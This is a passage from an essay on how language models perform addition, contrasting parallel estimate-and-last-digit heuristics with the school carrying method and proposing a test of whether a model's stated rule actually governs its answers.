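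The parallel routes suggest another explanation for the answer 115. Suppose a model correctly determines that 68 + 57 ends in 5 but estimates the sum as 118. The nearest number ending in 5 is 115, so the answer is 10 too low without a dropped carry. An estimate of 131 would give 135. Unlike a model that only drops carries, such a model should make errors that are 10 too high as well as 10 too low, even on sums that need no carry, such as 23 + 45. Researchers who assume that 115 comes from a dropped carry may therefore be looking for the wrong procedure.

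A set of heuristics that gives the right sums could still be a rule, even if it has many parts. The addition method taught in schools also relies on a memorized table of 100 single-digit sums, along with an instruction for carrying. The important difference is that the school method applies the same table to every column, so it works for numbers of any length. A heuristic for numbers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with numbers in the millions, so a network that relied on such heuristics would need new ones for each new range. This could be one reason why some models' accuracy collapses just beyond the lengths they were trained on.

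Within its range, though, a set of heuristics may always give the same answers as addition. You could then say that it computes addition there, but the mechanism alone would not make its occasional misses count as errors, just as it would not for the machine whose gear slips.

Claude's description of carrying is more relevant to that question, even though it did not match what the network had done. People often add numbers by a shortcut and then defend the answer with the method they learned at school. If the two disagree, they redo the sum and accept the school method's result, which shows that they treat that method as the standard. Researchers could test a model the same way by finding a sum that its quick route gets wrong and asking it to check the answer. If it works through the carries, changes its wrong answer of 115 to the correct 125 and keeps the correction, the rule it states has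 some authority over its answers. If it writes out the carries correctly and still answers 115, the stated rule has little influence on what it does.
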